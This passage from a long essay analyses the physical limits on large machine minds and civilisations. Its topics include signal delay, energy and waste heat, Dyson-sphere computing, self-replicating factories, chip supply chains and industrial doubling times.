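Sandberg argues that such a mind could still be unified if it worked in layers, as the human brain does. A person catches a falling cup before thinking about it, because fast, low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower upper levels step in only when needed. People also feel that they consciously started actions that lower levels began several hundred milliseconds earlier. In a planet-sized mind, nodes could work in picoseconds, groups of nodes 30 metres across could reach agreement every 100 nanoseconds, and the whole could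 act about 25 times a second. The top level of a mind the size of Uranos could take only about four steps an hour. As the later post points out, a civilisation arranged like this might find the pace of the outside world convenient, even though the world would seem frozen to the civilisation's fastest members.

Layers work best when the upper levels need only summaries. If a decision depends on details scattered through the whole system, the lower levels must send those details up and wait for an answer.

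### Amdahl's law

Adding processors speeds up only the part of a task that can be divided. The computer designer Gene Amdahl used this point to defend single fast processors in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967). In its modern form, Amdahl's law states that if a fraction p of the work can be divided among N processors and the rest must run in sequence, the task finishes

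1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

times as fast. If 99 per cent of the work can be divided, a thousand processors finish it 91 times as fast, and no number of processors can finish it more than 100 times as fast. In a mind, the part that must run in sequence includes every step of reasoning that needs the result of the step before.

Critics of this argument reply that people use larger computers for larger problems. If a thousand processors spend 1 per cent of their time on work that must run in sequence and the rest on work they can share, they do 990 times as much as one processor would in the same time. A civilisation that kept adding minds could therefore think about more and more, but it could not finish one long chain of reasoning much sooner.

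### Delays in today's AI clusters

Engineers who build large AI systems already face these delays. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) calls the speed of light "a key bottleneck" and describes two-storey data centres, which shorten the cables between chips. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a Meta cluster of over 100,000 chips, signals take 7 times as long between racks as within one, 15 times as long between zones of the same building, and 30 times as long between buildings.

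*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports message delays in Meta's training runs on 100,000 chips. Within a building, 99 per cent of messages arrived within 40 microseconds; between buildings, 99 per cent arrived within 85 microseconds. A chip running at two billion cycles per second completes 170,000 cycles in 85 microseconds. Meta therefore keeps chips that constantly exchange results in the same zone, while successive stages of the model can be in different zones and each building processes its own share of the data. Only 11 per cent of the traffic passes between buildings.

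Over short distances, most of the delay comes from hardware rather than the speed of light. In *Every μs Matters*, Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026) reduced the time that four neighbouring chips need to combine small results from 11.0 to 2.37 microseconds, close to the minimum for that hardware. Light travels about 700 metres in 2.37 microseconds, so memory and switches must account for nearly all of the delay. Better hardware could make it much shorter before reaching a physical limit.

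Delay still reduces efficiency, though less than one might expect. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, divided a fixed amount of training among 4,096 chips, the case Amdahl's law describes, and achieved about 80 per cent of the ideal speed. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) estimated that delay would make training runs of more than 10^31 operations infeasible with the methods and chips of the time, but that new methods or much faster networks could raise this limit by at least a few orders of magnitude.

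One such method is to exchange results less often. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* presents a design for a single training run across 23 sites linked by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. A signal travels that distance in 24 milliseconds, and the sites exchange results once every five seconds, so communication would lengthen the run by at most 5 per cent. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), each site trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others, and a central program merges the copies in the background. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way across four regions of the United States performed as well as one trained in a single data centre.

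Learning can therefore tolerate long delays, but delays matter more when a model is generating an answer. The model produces text one piece at a time, each depending on the last, and its chips must exchange results many times per piece. Shen and colleagues' faster exchange cut the time per piece by 8.7 per cent in one test.

### One mind or many

The main argument for a single tightly connected mind is that it can do anything a group of loosely connected minds can, but not vice versa. Epoch AI gives this as a reason companies prefer one large site to many small ones. Some problems need all the relevant information in one place, and a single mind does not have to negotiate with itself or explain its discoveries to others.

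In *Ultimate Limits to Computation*, a message to an internet discussion list, Brown (1999) argues for many minds. Most hard problems need little coordination, so messages only have to be fast compared with the time a problem takes to solve. A civilisation would also have many separate things to think about, such as mathematics, art and economic competition. Brown imagines millions of computers, each with the mass of a few Earths or more, spread over tens of light years. The civilisation's size would then depend on how much social coherence it was willing to give up for more computing power.

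A group of widely separated minds could be far less coherent than a single mind. If the minds ran a million times faster than human ones, a message across ten light years would take ten million subjective years. They could share discoveries but could hardly follow a common plan. But a group of minds can survive the loss of a member. In the decoupled training method, if one site stalls, the others carry on and the stalled site catches up later.

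Signal delay, heat and wiring all make a larger mind slower or less unified, and much of a civilisation's work doesn't require a single mind. The case for many minds is therefore stronger than the case for one large mind, at least for a civilisation that wants to think fast. A civilisation that valued unity more could choose to think slowly, since a mind the size of the Earth could act as a whole at human speed if signal delay were the only limit.

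A civilisation can grow more complex even if the size of each mind is limited, because minds that have to work apart can specialise and so add roles. Links are harder to add. If every part of a solid machine communicated with every other, the number of links would grow with the sixth power of the machine's radius. Most minds would therefore have to communicate mainly with their neighbours, as the nodes in Zeus do.

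## Energy and heat limits on a planet and around a star

A civilisation of many separate minds can keep adding members only while it has enough power to run them and can get rid of their heat. The number it can run depends on the power it can spare for computing, the number of operations its hardware performs per joule, and the number of operations each mind needs per second.

### How far present hardware is from the limits

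The world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026). That is an average of 47 gigawatts, or about 0.24 per cent of the power humanity uses for everything. In 2025 the agency projected that the total would rise to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030.

Sharma estimates that AI hardware now performs about 10^12 floating-point operations per joule. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. Manufacturers quote peak figures 4 to 40 times as high, but real workloads lose much of this to moving data, cooling and idle time. New chips are not always more efficient. Nvidia's Rubin chips of 2026 are faster than its Blackwell chips of 2024 but draw about twice the power, so they perform about the same number of operations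 per joule.

At room temperature, Landauer's principle allows at most 3.5 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. Sharma's figure counts floating-point operations, each of which erases many bits, so dividing the Landauer limit by it gives a factor of 350 million, which overstates how much conventional hardware could improve. A computer that combines two random 16-bit numbers into one 16-bit result and discards the originals must erase at least 16 bits. With ordinary logic gates, a 16-bit multiplication erases closer to a thousand, because it takes roughly that many gates and each erases about one bit. The limit for conventional hardware at room temperature is therefore between 3.5 × 10^17 and 2 × 10^19 operations per joule. Even the lower figure is 350,000 times what present hardware achieves, and reversible computers could exceed both.

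A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If it performs 10^16 operations per second (one brain-equivalent), it gets 5 × 10^14 operations per joule. That is 500 times as many as today's AI chips, though Sharma's range for this ratio is 50 to 5,000. Those chips therefore need about 10 kilowatts to supply one brain-equivalent of computing.

Sharma uses these figures to calculate how much machine thought each level of the Kardashev scale could support. The calculation uses Carl Sagan's continuous version of the scale,

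K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10,

where P is power in watts. Humanity is at 0.73. Type I is 10^16 watts in this version, only about a seventeenth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The table assumes that each civilisation spends all its power on computing, with the hardware of 2026.

| Civilisation | Power (watts) | Operations per second | Brain-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity now | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^9 |
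| Type I | 10^16 | 10^28 | 10^12 |
| Type II | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^38 | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| Type III | 4 × 10^37 | 4 × 10^49 | 4 × 10^33 |

The last column is uncertain by a factor of ten either way, like the brain-equivalent. Sharma's other assumptions, such as the share of data centres' work that is AI, raise the uncertainty in some estimates to a factor of 30 to 100. The AI hardware running in 2024 came to between 10^5 and 10^7 brain-equivalents.

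Sharma concludes that physical capacity does not limit machine thought today. That is true of the computing people now do, but the two billion brain-equivalents in the first row are only a quarter of the number of human brains. A machine society as numerous as humanity would need four times the world's present power of 20 terawatts for thinking alone. With hardware at 3.5 × 10^17 operations per joule, 20 terawatts would run 7 × 10^14 brain-equivalents.

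### Whether physics could stop growth this century

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI that can do most human work could make the world economy grow by 30 per cent a year. They think physical limits are very unlikely to prevent this during this century, because the economy is still too far below them. They estimate that physics would allow about 10^40 operations a year on Earth, enough for 10^17 virtual workers.

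That estimate depends heavily on better hardware. At Sharma's 10^12 operations per joule, 10^40 operations a year would take 3 × 10^20 watts, almost 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At 3.5 × 10^17 operations per joule, they would take 9 × 10^14 watts, about 45 times the power humanity uses now.

Erdil and Besiroglu are a little less confident about energy and land, which they call unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land is built up, so they see room for the economy to grow at least a hundredfold even if efficiency never improves. But an economy growing at 30 per cent a year would be a hundred times as large after 18 years. If its energy use grew at the same rate, after 35 years it would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Their argument is a good reason to think that very fast growth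 could start, but it is much less useful for judging how long that growth could last on one planet.

Sharma estimates that if the largest AI training runs grew tenfold every year until 2035, hardware would have to reach 10^18 to 10^19 operations per joule, even if the energy spent on the runs rose by a factor of 100 to 1,000. That is about the limit for conventional chips at room temperature. If the runs grew at the historical pace of about 3.5-fold a year, a hundredfold improvement in efficiency would be enough. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) describes a working paper by the astronomers Greg Laughlin, Fred Adams and colleagues, who calculated that if computing kept growing at its current rate, it would need more power than the Earth receives in about a century's time. All of these projections extend exponential growth a long way, and growth could slow for many reasons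 before it reached physical limits.

### Waste heat on a planet

A planet-bound civilisation would run into trouble with heat before it ran out of energy. Almost all the energy a society uses ends up as heat, whether it first drives a processor, a train or a furnace. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, describe the effect with a simple energy balance:

(S/4)(1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴.

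The left side contains the sunlight the planet absorbs and the waste heat Q, both in watts per square metre. S is the strength of sunlight at the planet's distance, and A is the fraction the planet reflects, about 0.3 for the Earth. The right side is the heat that escapes to space from a surface at temperature T, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and τ allows for the greenhouse effect. If Q rises, T rises until the two sides are equal again. Clean energy does not avoid this warming. A fusion reactor emits no carbon dioxide, but it still adds heat from energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei.

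Solar power adds less heat than nuclear power because the planet would have absorbed 70 per cent of the sunlight anyway. A perfectly black panel therefore adds 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of sunlight it captures. If it turns 20 per cent of that sunlight into electricity, it adds about 1.5 watts of heat per watt of electricity, compared with roughly 3 for a nuclear power station. Covering the whole Earth with black panels would collect 1.7 × 10^17 watts, a Kardashev level of 1.12, and warm the planet by about 27°C. If sunlight were collected in space instead, all the energy beamed down would be new heat. Wind and water power add hardly any heat, since their energy was already turning into heat, but they may not be plentiful enough.

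Waste heat now amounts to 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. The table, calculated with Balbi and Lingam's formula, shows how larger amounts of waste heat from non-solar sources would affect the Earth.

| Power (watts) | Kardashev level | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^13 (now) | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.01°C |
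| 10^15 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.6°C |
| 10^16 | 1.0 | 20 | 6°C |
| 9 × 10^16 | 1.1 | 170 | 42°C |

Balbi and Lingam cite models in which a rapid warming of about 6°C is enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. At around 42°C of warming, so much water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere that the planet starts to lose its oceans to space. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, the Earth would reach the first threshold in about 310 years and the second in about 420. At 1 per cent, these times would double.

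Balbi and Lingam estimate that a civilisation on an Earth-like planet could reach a Kardashev level of at most 0.85 to 0.9. This appears to be a mistake in units, since the table shows that a level of 0.9 would warm the Earth by less than one degree. They calculate the ceiling from the difference between the strongest and weakest starlight under which a planet can keep liquid water. For a star like the Sun, that difference is about 0.7 to 1.5 times the sunlight at the Earth's orbit, or 950 to 2,000 watts per square metre. Multiplying by the Earth's surface area, as their equation requires, gives a level of about 1.2. One gets the published figures only by leaving the difference in multiples of the Earth's sunlight. Their equation is deliberately lenient, because it treats waste heat as if it arrived from outside the atmosphere. For the Earth itself, the thresholds in the table suggest a ceiling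 of 1.0 to 1.1, close to Type I.

That ceiling applies only if the planet must stay fit for life. A civilisation of machines could exceed it, because machines don't need oceans or crops. A bare planet the size of the Earth with a surface at 100°C could get rid of roughly 4 × 10^17 watts of waste heat, about 20,000 times humanity's present power. At 1,000 K, Sandberg's guess at the highest temperature molecular machinery could withstand, it could get rid of 3 × 10^19 watts. The planet would have to lose its water first, since an atmosphere full of steam traps heat.

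An artificial civilisation would gain more computing by improving its hardware than by tolerating more heat. A 3,000-fold increase in power, from 10^16 to 3 × 10^19 watts, would raise its computing by less than that, because erasing each bit takes more energy at the higher temperature. Improving present chips to the lower of the two limits for conventional hardware would multiply its computing by 350,000 without producing extra heat.

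A civilisation could use more power and still keep its planet habitable. A sunshade in orbit could offset the machines' waste heat by blocking an equal amount of sunlight. If it blocked all sunlight, the machines could release about 1.2 × 10^17 watts with the surface at today's temperature, but the planet would be permanently dark. Balbi and Lingam also suggest moving industry into space or onto lifeless worlds.

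*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis, 2025) compares ten scenarios for human technology 1,000 years from now. People use less energy than today in two of them, and more than a Type I civilisation in only one. In that one, artificial minds spread through the solar system while energy use grows by 1 per cent a year, reaching about 3 × 10^17 watts. In several others, technology spreads nearly as far on a tiny fraction of the power. The scenarios are not forecasts, but they illustrate how a civilisation could spread, and perhaps become more complex, without using much more energy.

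### How much computing a star allows

A civilisation around a star has far more power and much more room for radiators than one confined to a planet. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) calculates the maximum rate at which a Dyson sphere could erase bits.

A sphere that catches all of a star's light has to radiate the same amount of energy back into space because it cannot store it. Wright (2020) notes in a review that in less than 1,000 years the Sun gives off enough energy to pull Jupiter apart and throw all of its atoms out of the solar system. The light that leaves the sphere is cooler than the light that arrives, so it carries more entropy for the same energy. Computers can use that difference to get rid of the entropy from erasing bits.

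Thermal radiation with power L and temperature T carries entropy at the rate (4/3)L/T. (For ordinary heat the factor would be 1; light has the extra third because it exerts pressure.) Starlight arrives at the temperature of the star's surface, T\*, and leaves at the temperature of the sphere, T. The sphere can therefore produce entropy at the rate

(4/3)L(1/T − 1/T\*).

Each erased bit produces at least k ln 2 of entropy, so the maximum number of bits erased per second is

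r = (4/3)(L/(kT ln 2))(1 − T/T\*).

The last factor is the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of the energy that any engine could turn into work between those two temperatures.

The builders can choose the sphere's size, which sets its temperature through L = 4πR²σT⁴. For a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance, R is 1.5 × 10^11 metres, L is 3.83 × 10^26 watts, and T is about 394 K. Erasing a bit at that temperature takes 3.8 × 10^-21 joules. The Sun's surface is at 5,772 K, so the Carnot factor is 0.93, and the erasure rate r is 1.3 × 10^47 bits per second. Sandberg's Uranos, a Dyson sphere of the same size and temperature, erases about a tenth as many bits per second.

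If every floating-point operation erased a thousand bits, this sphere could run about 10^28 brain-equivalents, several hundred thousand times Sharma's figure for a Type II civilisation.

Wright's formula gives an upper limit that assumes ideal equipment, including optical circulators, which send light through a system in only one direction. With these, a sphere could collect starlight without radiating any of its own heat back at the star.

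### One cold shell, nested shells or a small hot swarm

Larger shells are cooler, so they can erase more bits with the same energy. The table applies Wright's formula to shells of different sizes around the Sun. One astronomical unit (au) is the Earth's distance from the Sun.

| Radius (au) | Temperature (K) | Area compared with 1 au | Bits erased per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1,000 | 0.024 | 4.4 × 10^46 |
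| 1 | 394 | 1 | 1.3 × 10^47 |
| 10 | 124 | 100 | 4.2 × 10^47 |
| 500 | 18 | 250,000 | 3.0 × 10^48 |
| 9,700 | 4 | 94 million | 1.3 × 10^49 |

Sandberg's answer was a single huge, cold shell, which was supposed to erase 1.2 × 10^50 bits per second. Sandberg's own formula gives about 3 × 10^48, some 40 times less. The higher figure is impossible for a star like the Sun because the shell would have to be colder than half a kelvin, and empty space is already warmer than that. The cosmic background radiation is at 2.7 K, and according to the 2020 review, the effect of all the radiation in the Sun's neighbourhood is about 4 K.

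By Wright's formula, a rate of 3 × 10^48 would require a shell about 500 au in radius, more than ten times Neptune's distance from the Sun. Signals would take almost six days to cross from one side to the other. A shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance would need about the mass of the Earth. The same mass spread over a sphere 500 au in radius would make a film 40 nanometres thick, and at 9,700 au the film would be about one atom thick.

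Robert Bradbury proposed using several shells, one inside another, an arrangement known as a Matrioshka brain after the Russian nesting dolls. The innermost shell runs on starlight, and each shell outside it runs on the waste heat of the one before. It sounds thrifty to use the same energy several times. Wright finds, however, that it adds nothing to the number of bits a civilisation can erase. If the inner shell is at temperature T₁ and the outer one at T₂, the entropy they can produce between them is proportional to

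(1/T₁ − 1/T\*) + (1/T₂ − 1/T₁) = 1/T₂ − 1/T\*.

The inner shell's temperature cancels out, so the outer shell alone could do all the work. The civilisation would not need to build or steer the inner one.

With less than ideal engines, an extra shell reduces the total computing. Wright uses a standard formula for engines that run at full power, which have to waste some energy because heat takes time to flow. With these engines, adding a shell at 1,000 K inside one at 394 K would reduce the total by about 18 per cent.

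But this holds only for computers close to Landauer's limit. Far above it, an operation takes about the same energy at any temperature, so the amount of computing depends on how much work the civilisation can get out of the starlight. Nesting shells increases that work, because work done in one shell turns into heat that the next shell out can partly reuse. Wright calculates that five shells at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K could do work equal to 3.6 times the energy the star supplies. Most of these shells would be enormous, but the two innermost, at 1,000 K and 300 K, would do 1.5 times the star's energy in work. A 300 K shell alone would do 0.95 times, and adding the 1,000 K shell would increase the total area by less than 1 per cent. Bradbury's design therefore suits a civilisation with computers like today's better than one whose computers are near Landauer's limit.

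A civilisation short of building material should build a small, hot shell, the opposite of what Sandberg suggested. In the table, the shell at 1,000 K has only 2.4 per cent of the area of the one at the Earth's distance, but it erases 35 per cent as many bits. If both are equally thick, the hotter shell erases almost 15 times as many bits per kilogram. Doubling the mass of a large shell and spreading it over a wider sphere raises its computing rate by only about 19 per cent, because the rate grows as the fourth root of the mass.

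The case for staying close to the star is even stronger for a single collector. Moving outwards lowers its temperature a little but greatly reduces the light it receives, since sunlight weakens with the square of the distance. In theory, the best place is less than one stellar radius above the star's surface. Nothing known could survive there, so in practice the collector should be as close as its parts can withstand. Wright expects real Dyson spheres to be small and hot for this reason, and finds that adding mass already brings little extra benefit once a civilisation is using about a tenth of the starlight.

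This makes small, hot collectors the most sensible design for a civilisation starting out, if its hardware works at such temperatures. Today's chips fail at a few hundred degrees Celsius at most, so they would have to stay further from the star. Large cold shells make sense only for a civilisation that has more matter than it can use elsewhere and can tolerate long delays.

None of these shells could be solid. The star would exert no overall pull on a uniform shell around it, so nothing would keep the shell centred, and even a slight push could send it drifting into the star. The star's gravity would also make the shell buckle. A real Dyson sphere would have to be a swarm of separate collectors, which shade one another if they orbit at random. Wright finds that a swarm meant for computing should orbit at about 70 per cent of the radius of a complete shell with the same area. About an eighth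 of the starlight would escape through the gaps, but closing them would take more collectors than the extra light would justify.

### Using the star's mass

All these designs are limited by how brightly the star shines. Haqq-Misra and colleagues call this the luminosity limit, and contrast it with the much higher limit set by the star's mass. If a civilisation could convert the Sun's whole mass into energy, it could match the Sun's present output for about 15 trillion years. There is no easy way to do this with known physics. Fusing all the Sun's hydrogen into helium would release less than 1 per cent of that energy, enough to match the present output for around 70 billion years, compared with the Sun's natural lifetime of roughly ten billion.

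To get the hydrogen, the civilisation would have to lift gas off the star. Based on figures from Haqq-Misra and colleagues, this would take 0.2 to 20 per cent of the Sun's output. Removing the gas would also keep the Sun from swelling into a red giant. Reflecting heat back onto the star might also extend its life, since a star warmed from outside should, according to the 2020 review, expand, cool and dim.

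A civilisation could also use up a star faster than the star would burn naturally. Haqq-Misra and colleagues discuss Vidal's idea of "stellivores", civilisations that live on gas pulled from a companion star onto a white dwarf, neutron star or black hole. Astronomers know of many such pairs and explain them without any civilisation. The paper's figure for a neutron star is 2.8 × 10^40 joules a year, over two million times the Sun's output. At that rate, a civilisation would use up the Sun's entire mass in about six million years, even if it converted all of it into energy.

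Laughlin, Adams and colleagues describe a less extreme way to use a star's matter. Late in life, stars like the Sun become giants that blow off large amounts of carbon-rich dust. In their proposal, as Centauri Dreams recounts it, the dust assembles itself into tiny computing devices that communicate by radio and form a cloud about 220 au in radius. The cloud would have roughly the mass of the Earth and a temperature of 150 to 200 K, and could process up to 3 × 10^50 bits per second. That is about 2,400 times the rate for a Dyson sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun, mostly because a giant star is much brighter. But this phase lasts only about 10,000 years, and the wind that supplies the dust also carries the computer away, so it would need rebuilding about every 300 years.

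## Whether machines can maintain and reproduce their own industry

Even a civilisation that used a star's whole output would end if it could not replace its worn-out collectors. Von Neumann showed that a sufficiently complex machine can build another as complex as itself, but he assumed a supply of ready-made parts. A real industry has to make its parts from rock, using sunlight for energy. Its closure, the share of its needs that it supplies itself, measures how close it is to self-sufficiency.

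In the summer of 1980, a NASA team tried to design a factory with complete closure, and *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the result. By the team's standard, a robot that "reproduces" only by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot has a closure close to zero, however easily it does so.

### The lunar factory

The NASA design starts with a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon, which grows outwards in a circle using only local materials. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe its eight subsystems. A grid of radio beacons tells the mobile robots where they are. Paving robots use focused sunlight to melt the soil into slabs of basalt for the factory floor. Mining robots dig soil from a pit around the edge, haul it in and carry the waste back out. A chemical sector separates the soil into useful substances, a fabrication sector turns these into parts,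 and an assembly sector puts the parts together. The last two subsystems are a power plant and a computer, which is partly buried to protect it from radiation.

To reach closure, designers list everything the factory needs, identify what it cannot make, and add equipment or change the design to fill the gap. Each addition has needs of its own. A factory that wears out drill bits, for example, needs a grinding machine, which needs a motor, bearings and abrasive. The method works only if the list of new needs eventually stops growing.

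*LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to the study, argues that the factory can supply 100 per cent of its own materials if its chemical plant extracts every substance the other machines need. Even with all those materials, a factory may be unable to make some of its parts.

Electronics are the hardest parts to include, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip, while a girder can be a millimetre too long and still do its job. The team planned separate machinery for electronics and guessed that it would weigh about 7 tonnes and draw 20 kilowatts. *Self Replicating Machines on the Moon*, a later engineering paper, treats electric motors and their electronics as the key components of every robot, and the structures as relatively trivial. It proposes 3D-printing both the motors and the electronics.

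A factory that imports its electronics can look almost self-sufficient because electronics weigh little, but it cannot keep copying itself without those imports. If a 100-tonne factory makes 95 per cent of its own mass, each copy needs five tonnes of deliveries. Ten doublings produce 1,023 copies, which need over 5,000 tonnes.

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) propose starting with low closure and raising it over time. They estimate that landing about 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over some 20 years could start an industry that eventually sustains itself. People would operate the machines remotely at first. This approach is more plausible than landing a complete seed, but the industry would still have to solve the problem of making electronics later.

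### What a chip requires

Modern chip-making shows how large the remainder can be. According to SemiWiki, a chip plant is one of the most complex and expensive kinds of factory in the world because it must work with extreme precision while producing hundreds of millions of chips a year. It depends on firms that purify quartz, grow silicon crystals, mix special gases and build the machines that print circuits. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced of these machines, has about 5,000 suppliers.

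Even the United States cannot fully supply its own semiconductor industry. McKinsey's *The US semiconductor industry is on a roll* found that more than half of the country's semiconductor supply chains have too little domestic supply to meet the demand expected by 2030. *No Permits No Fabs*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise describes help from allies as essential for materials, gases and chemicals.

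An independent civilisation therefore has a minimum size. If each of 5,000 suppliers needed only 20 workers, human or robot, they would need 100,000 in total, not counting the workers at their own suppliers. The civilisation would need nearly all of these workers whether it made a thousand chips or a billion. It would also need a minimum number of specialised roles, so only a self-sustaining civilisation with simple hardware could itself be simple.

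Machines could manage with a smaller economy than people can, since they need no farms, schools or hospitals. They could also use older, coarser chips, which are easier to make but slower and less efficient. Nobody has worked out how small an industry could be and still make chips good enough to run a capable artificial mind.

Much of the knowledge in a chip plant isn't written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on the unwritten knowledge before then, and that more capable systems could rediscover it by trial and error. An AI that learned to run a machine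 could presumably pass on the skill by copying, which no human technician can do.

### How much machines still need people

In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a plant in which robots would build robots. According to Freitas and Zachary, it was to have 100 supervisors at first and 200 after five years, less than a tenth of the usual workforce for its output. People were still filling gaps in automation in 2026. Cotra mentions almost fully automated factories where someone still has to pick things up and put them down.

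Manufacturers now make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but Cotra and Lee agree that these are not yet very useful. Cotra mainly blames their software. Lee thinks their hands and reliability are further from human standards, and gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out.

Reliability matters even more without people. A population of robots can maintain itself only if each robot works longer between breakdowns than other robots spend repairing it, including the time to make spare parts. If each robot runs for a week and then needs a day of another robot's work, the population can maintain itself with plenty of time to spare, but if the repair takes two weeks of work, the population shrinks.

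Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. In January 2026, Cotra estimated a more than 50 per cent chance that AI could survive and multiply without any humans within ten years. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. These are personal judgements, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole production chain and count the people it still needs.

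### Yamakawa's 21 technologies

Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, lists the technologies an AI would need to survive alone.

| Group | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Self-repair; self-diagnosis; manufacturing and timely replacement; spare parts and materials handling; robustness and security; physical protection; self-replication |
| Resources | Energy supply; energy efficiency; obtaining materials |
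| Sensing | Recognition; advanced sensors |
| Learning | Evolutionary computing; self-supervised learning; reinforcement learning; transfer learning |
| Cooperation | Communication technology; communication between agents; judgement by human ethics; judgement by AI ethics; construction of new ethical rules |

Each technology has a difficulty rating from 1, solvable within a few years at most, to 5, which may take over a century. Yamakawa considers four situations, in which AI systems work with human help on site, with remote human help, alone on Earth, or alone in space. He concludes that complete independence would probably take more than 100 years at the current level of technology, and that human help could shorten this considerably, though it might still take several decades even with full support.

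Yamakawa obtained these ratings by asking versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to rate every item, in five runs. In four runs, the tasks were rated harder as human help decreased. The fifth, a second run with Gemini, reversed the order, so working alone in space was rated the easiest case. Most items in that run received a rating of 2.5, which implies a few decades at most.

The time estimates are almost worthless as forecasts. The models did not measure anything, and two runs with the same model disagree about whether human help makes a task easier or harder, so their agreement on other points means little. One run used a model whose knowledge ended in September 2021. Yamakawa also warns against trusting the ratings too much, but argues that human forecasts often have no clearer logic behind them. The list, which Yamakawa developed with ChatGPT, is more useful as a checklist. Of the items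 on it, learning methods already work well, while hardware such as chip factories remains the main obstacle.

### How fast an industry could copy itself

If machines could do all the work, their industry might grow very quickly. Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) estimates that with today's physical technology and plentiful AI, robots and their factories could double in number about once a year.

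US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. The note estimates that at this rate they could replace all their capital in about two years, or in a year or less if they ran factories day and night and managed them better.

The other method, which Davidson and Hadshar trust less, estimates how soon a robot pays for itself. A robot that does six times as much work as a $40,000-a-year labourer earns $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months, which is the starting estimate of the doubling time. Building new factories quickly would raise that to one or two years, and cheap AI engineering would bring it back down to about one year.

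Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed calculation in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The calculation uses US input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and data on how much equipment each industry has and how fast it wears out.

A made-up economy with two industries shows how the method works. Steelworks make steel, and workshops turn steel into machines. Both industries use the same kind of machine:

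- one machine in a steelworks makes 10 tonnes of steel a year;
- one machine in a workshop makes four new machines a year, each from 10 tonnes of steel;
- a tenth of all machines wear out every year.

With 100 machines, the best arrangement puts 80 in steelworks and 20 in workshops. The steelworks make 800 tonnes a year, exactly enough for the workshops to make 80 machines. Ten of these replace worn-out machines, so the stock grows at a rate of 70 per cent a year. If new machines start work at once, the stock doubles in almost exactly one year. If the machines were split evenly between the two industries, the steelworks would make enough steel for only 50 new machines, and growth would fall to 40 per cent a year.

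Binder solves the same problem for 398 industries. In matrix form,

x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

where x lists every industry's output. Ax is the output that industries use up as inputs, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. Only one mix of industries can keep growing together at the maximum rate. The table gives Binder's results for plants that run round the clock with realistic pauses for maintenance. Each row adds to the assumptions of the one above.

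| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers replace workers at an estimated cost | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| New equipment and buildings take time to install | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

A civilisation without people would have no human consumers to slow its growth, but computing for any purpose other than growth would slow it in the same way.

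Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for rapid growth. Machinery accounts for 1.1 per cent of US output but would make up 17 per cent at the maximum growth rate. For this reason, the first doubling of energy production takes about four years in the second part of Binder's series. The third part reconsiders production methods for an economy with cheap robot labour and estimates doubling times of four to eight months.

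Forethought's estimate is close to Binder's, but the two are not independent, because Forethought's Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method. Binder's version is more convincing because it includes the mines, power stations and suppliers that each factory depends on. Both estimates concern the economy's size rather than its complexity, since an economy that doubles with the same 398 industries gains no new roles.

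### Objections to annual doubling

Some readers of Binder's series argued that chip production could not expand so fast. Binder replied that chip plants are a small share of the capital required, and that a growing economy could allow for long construction times by starting plants earlier. Binder also admitted that chip-making might be hidden inside a larger sector in the tables and needed closer study.

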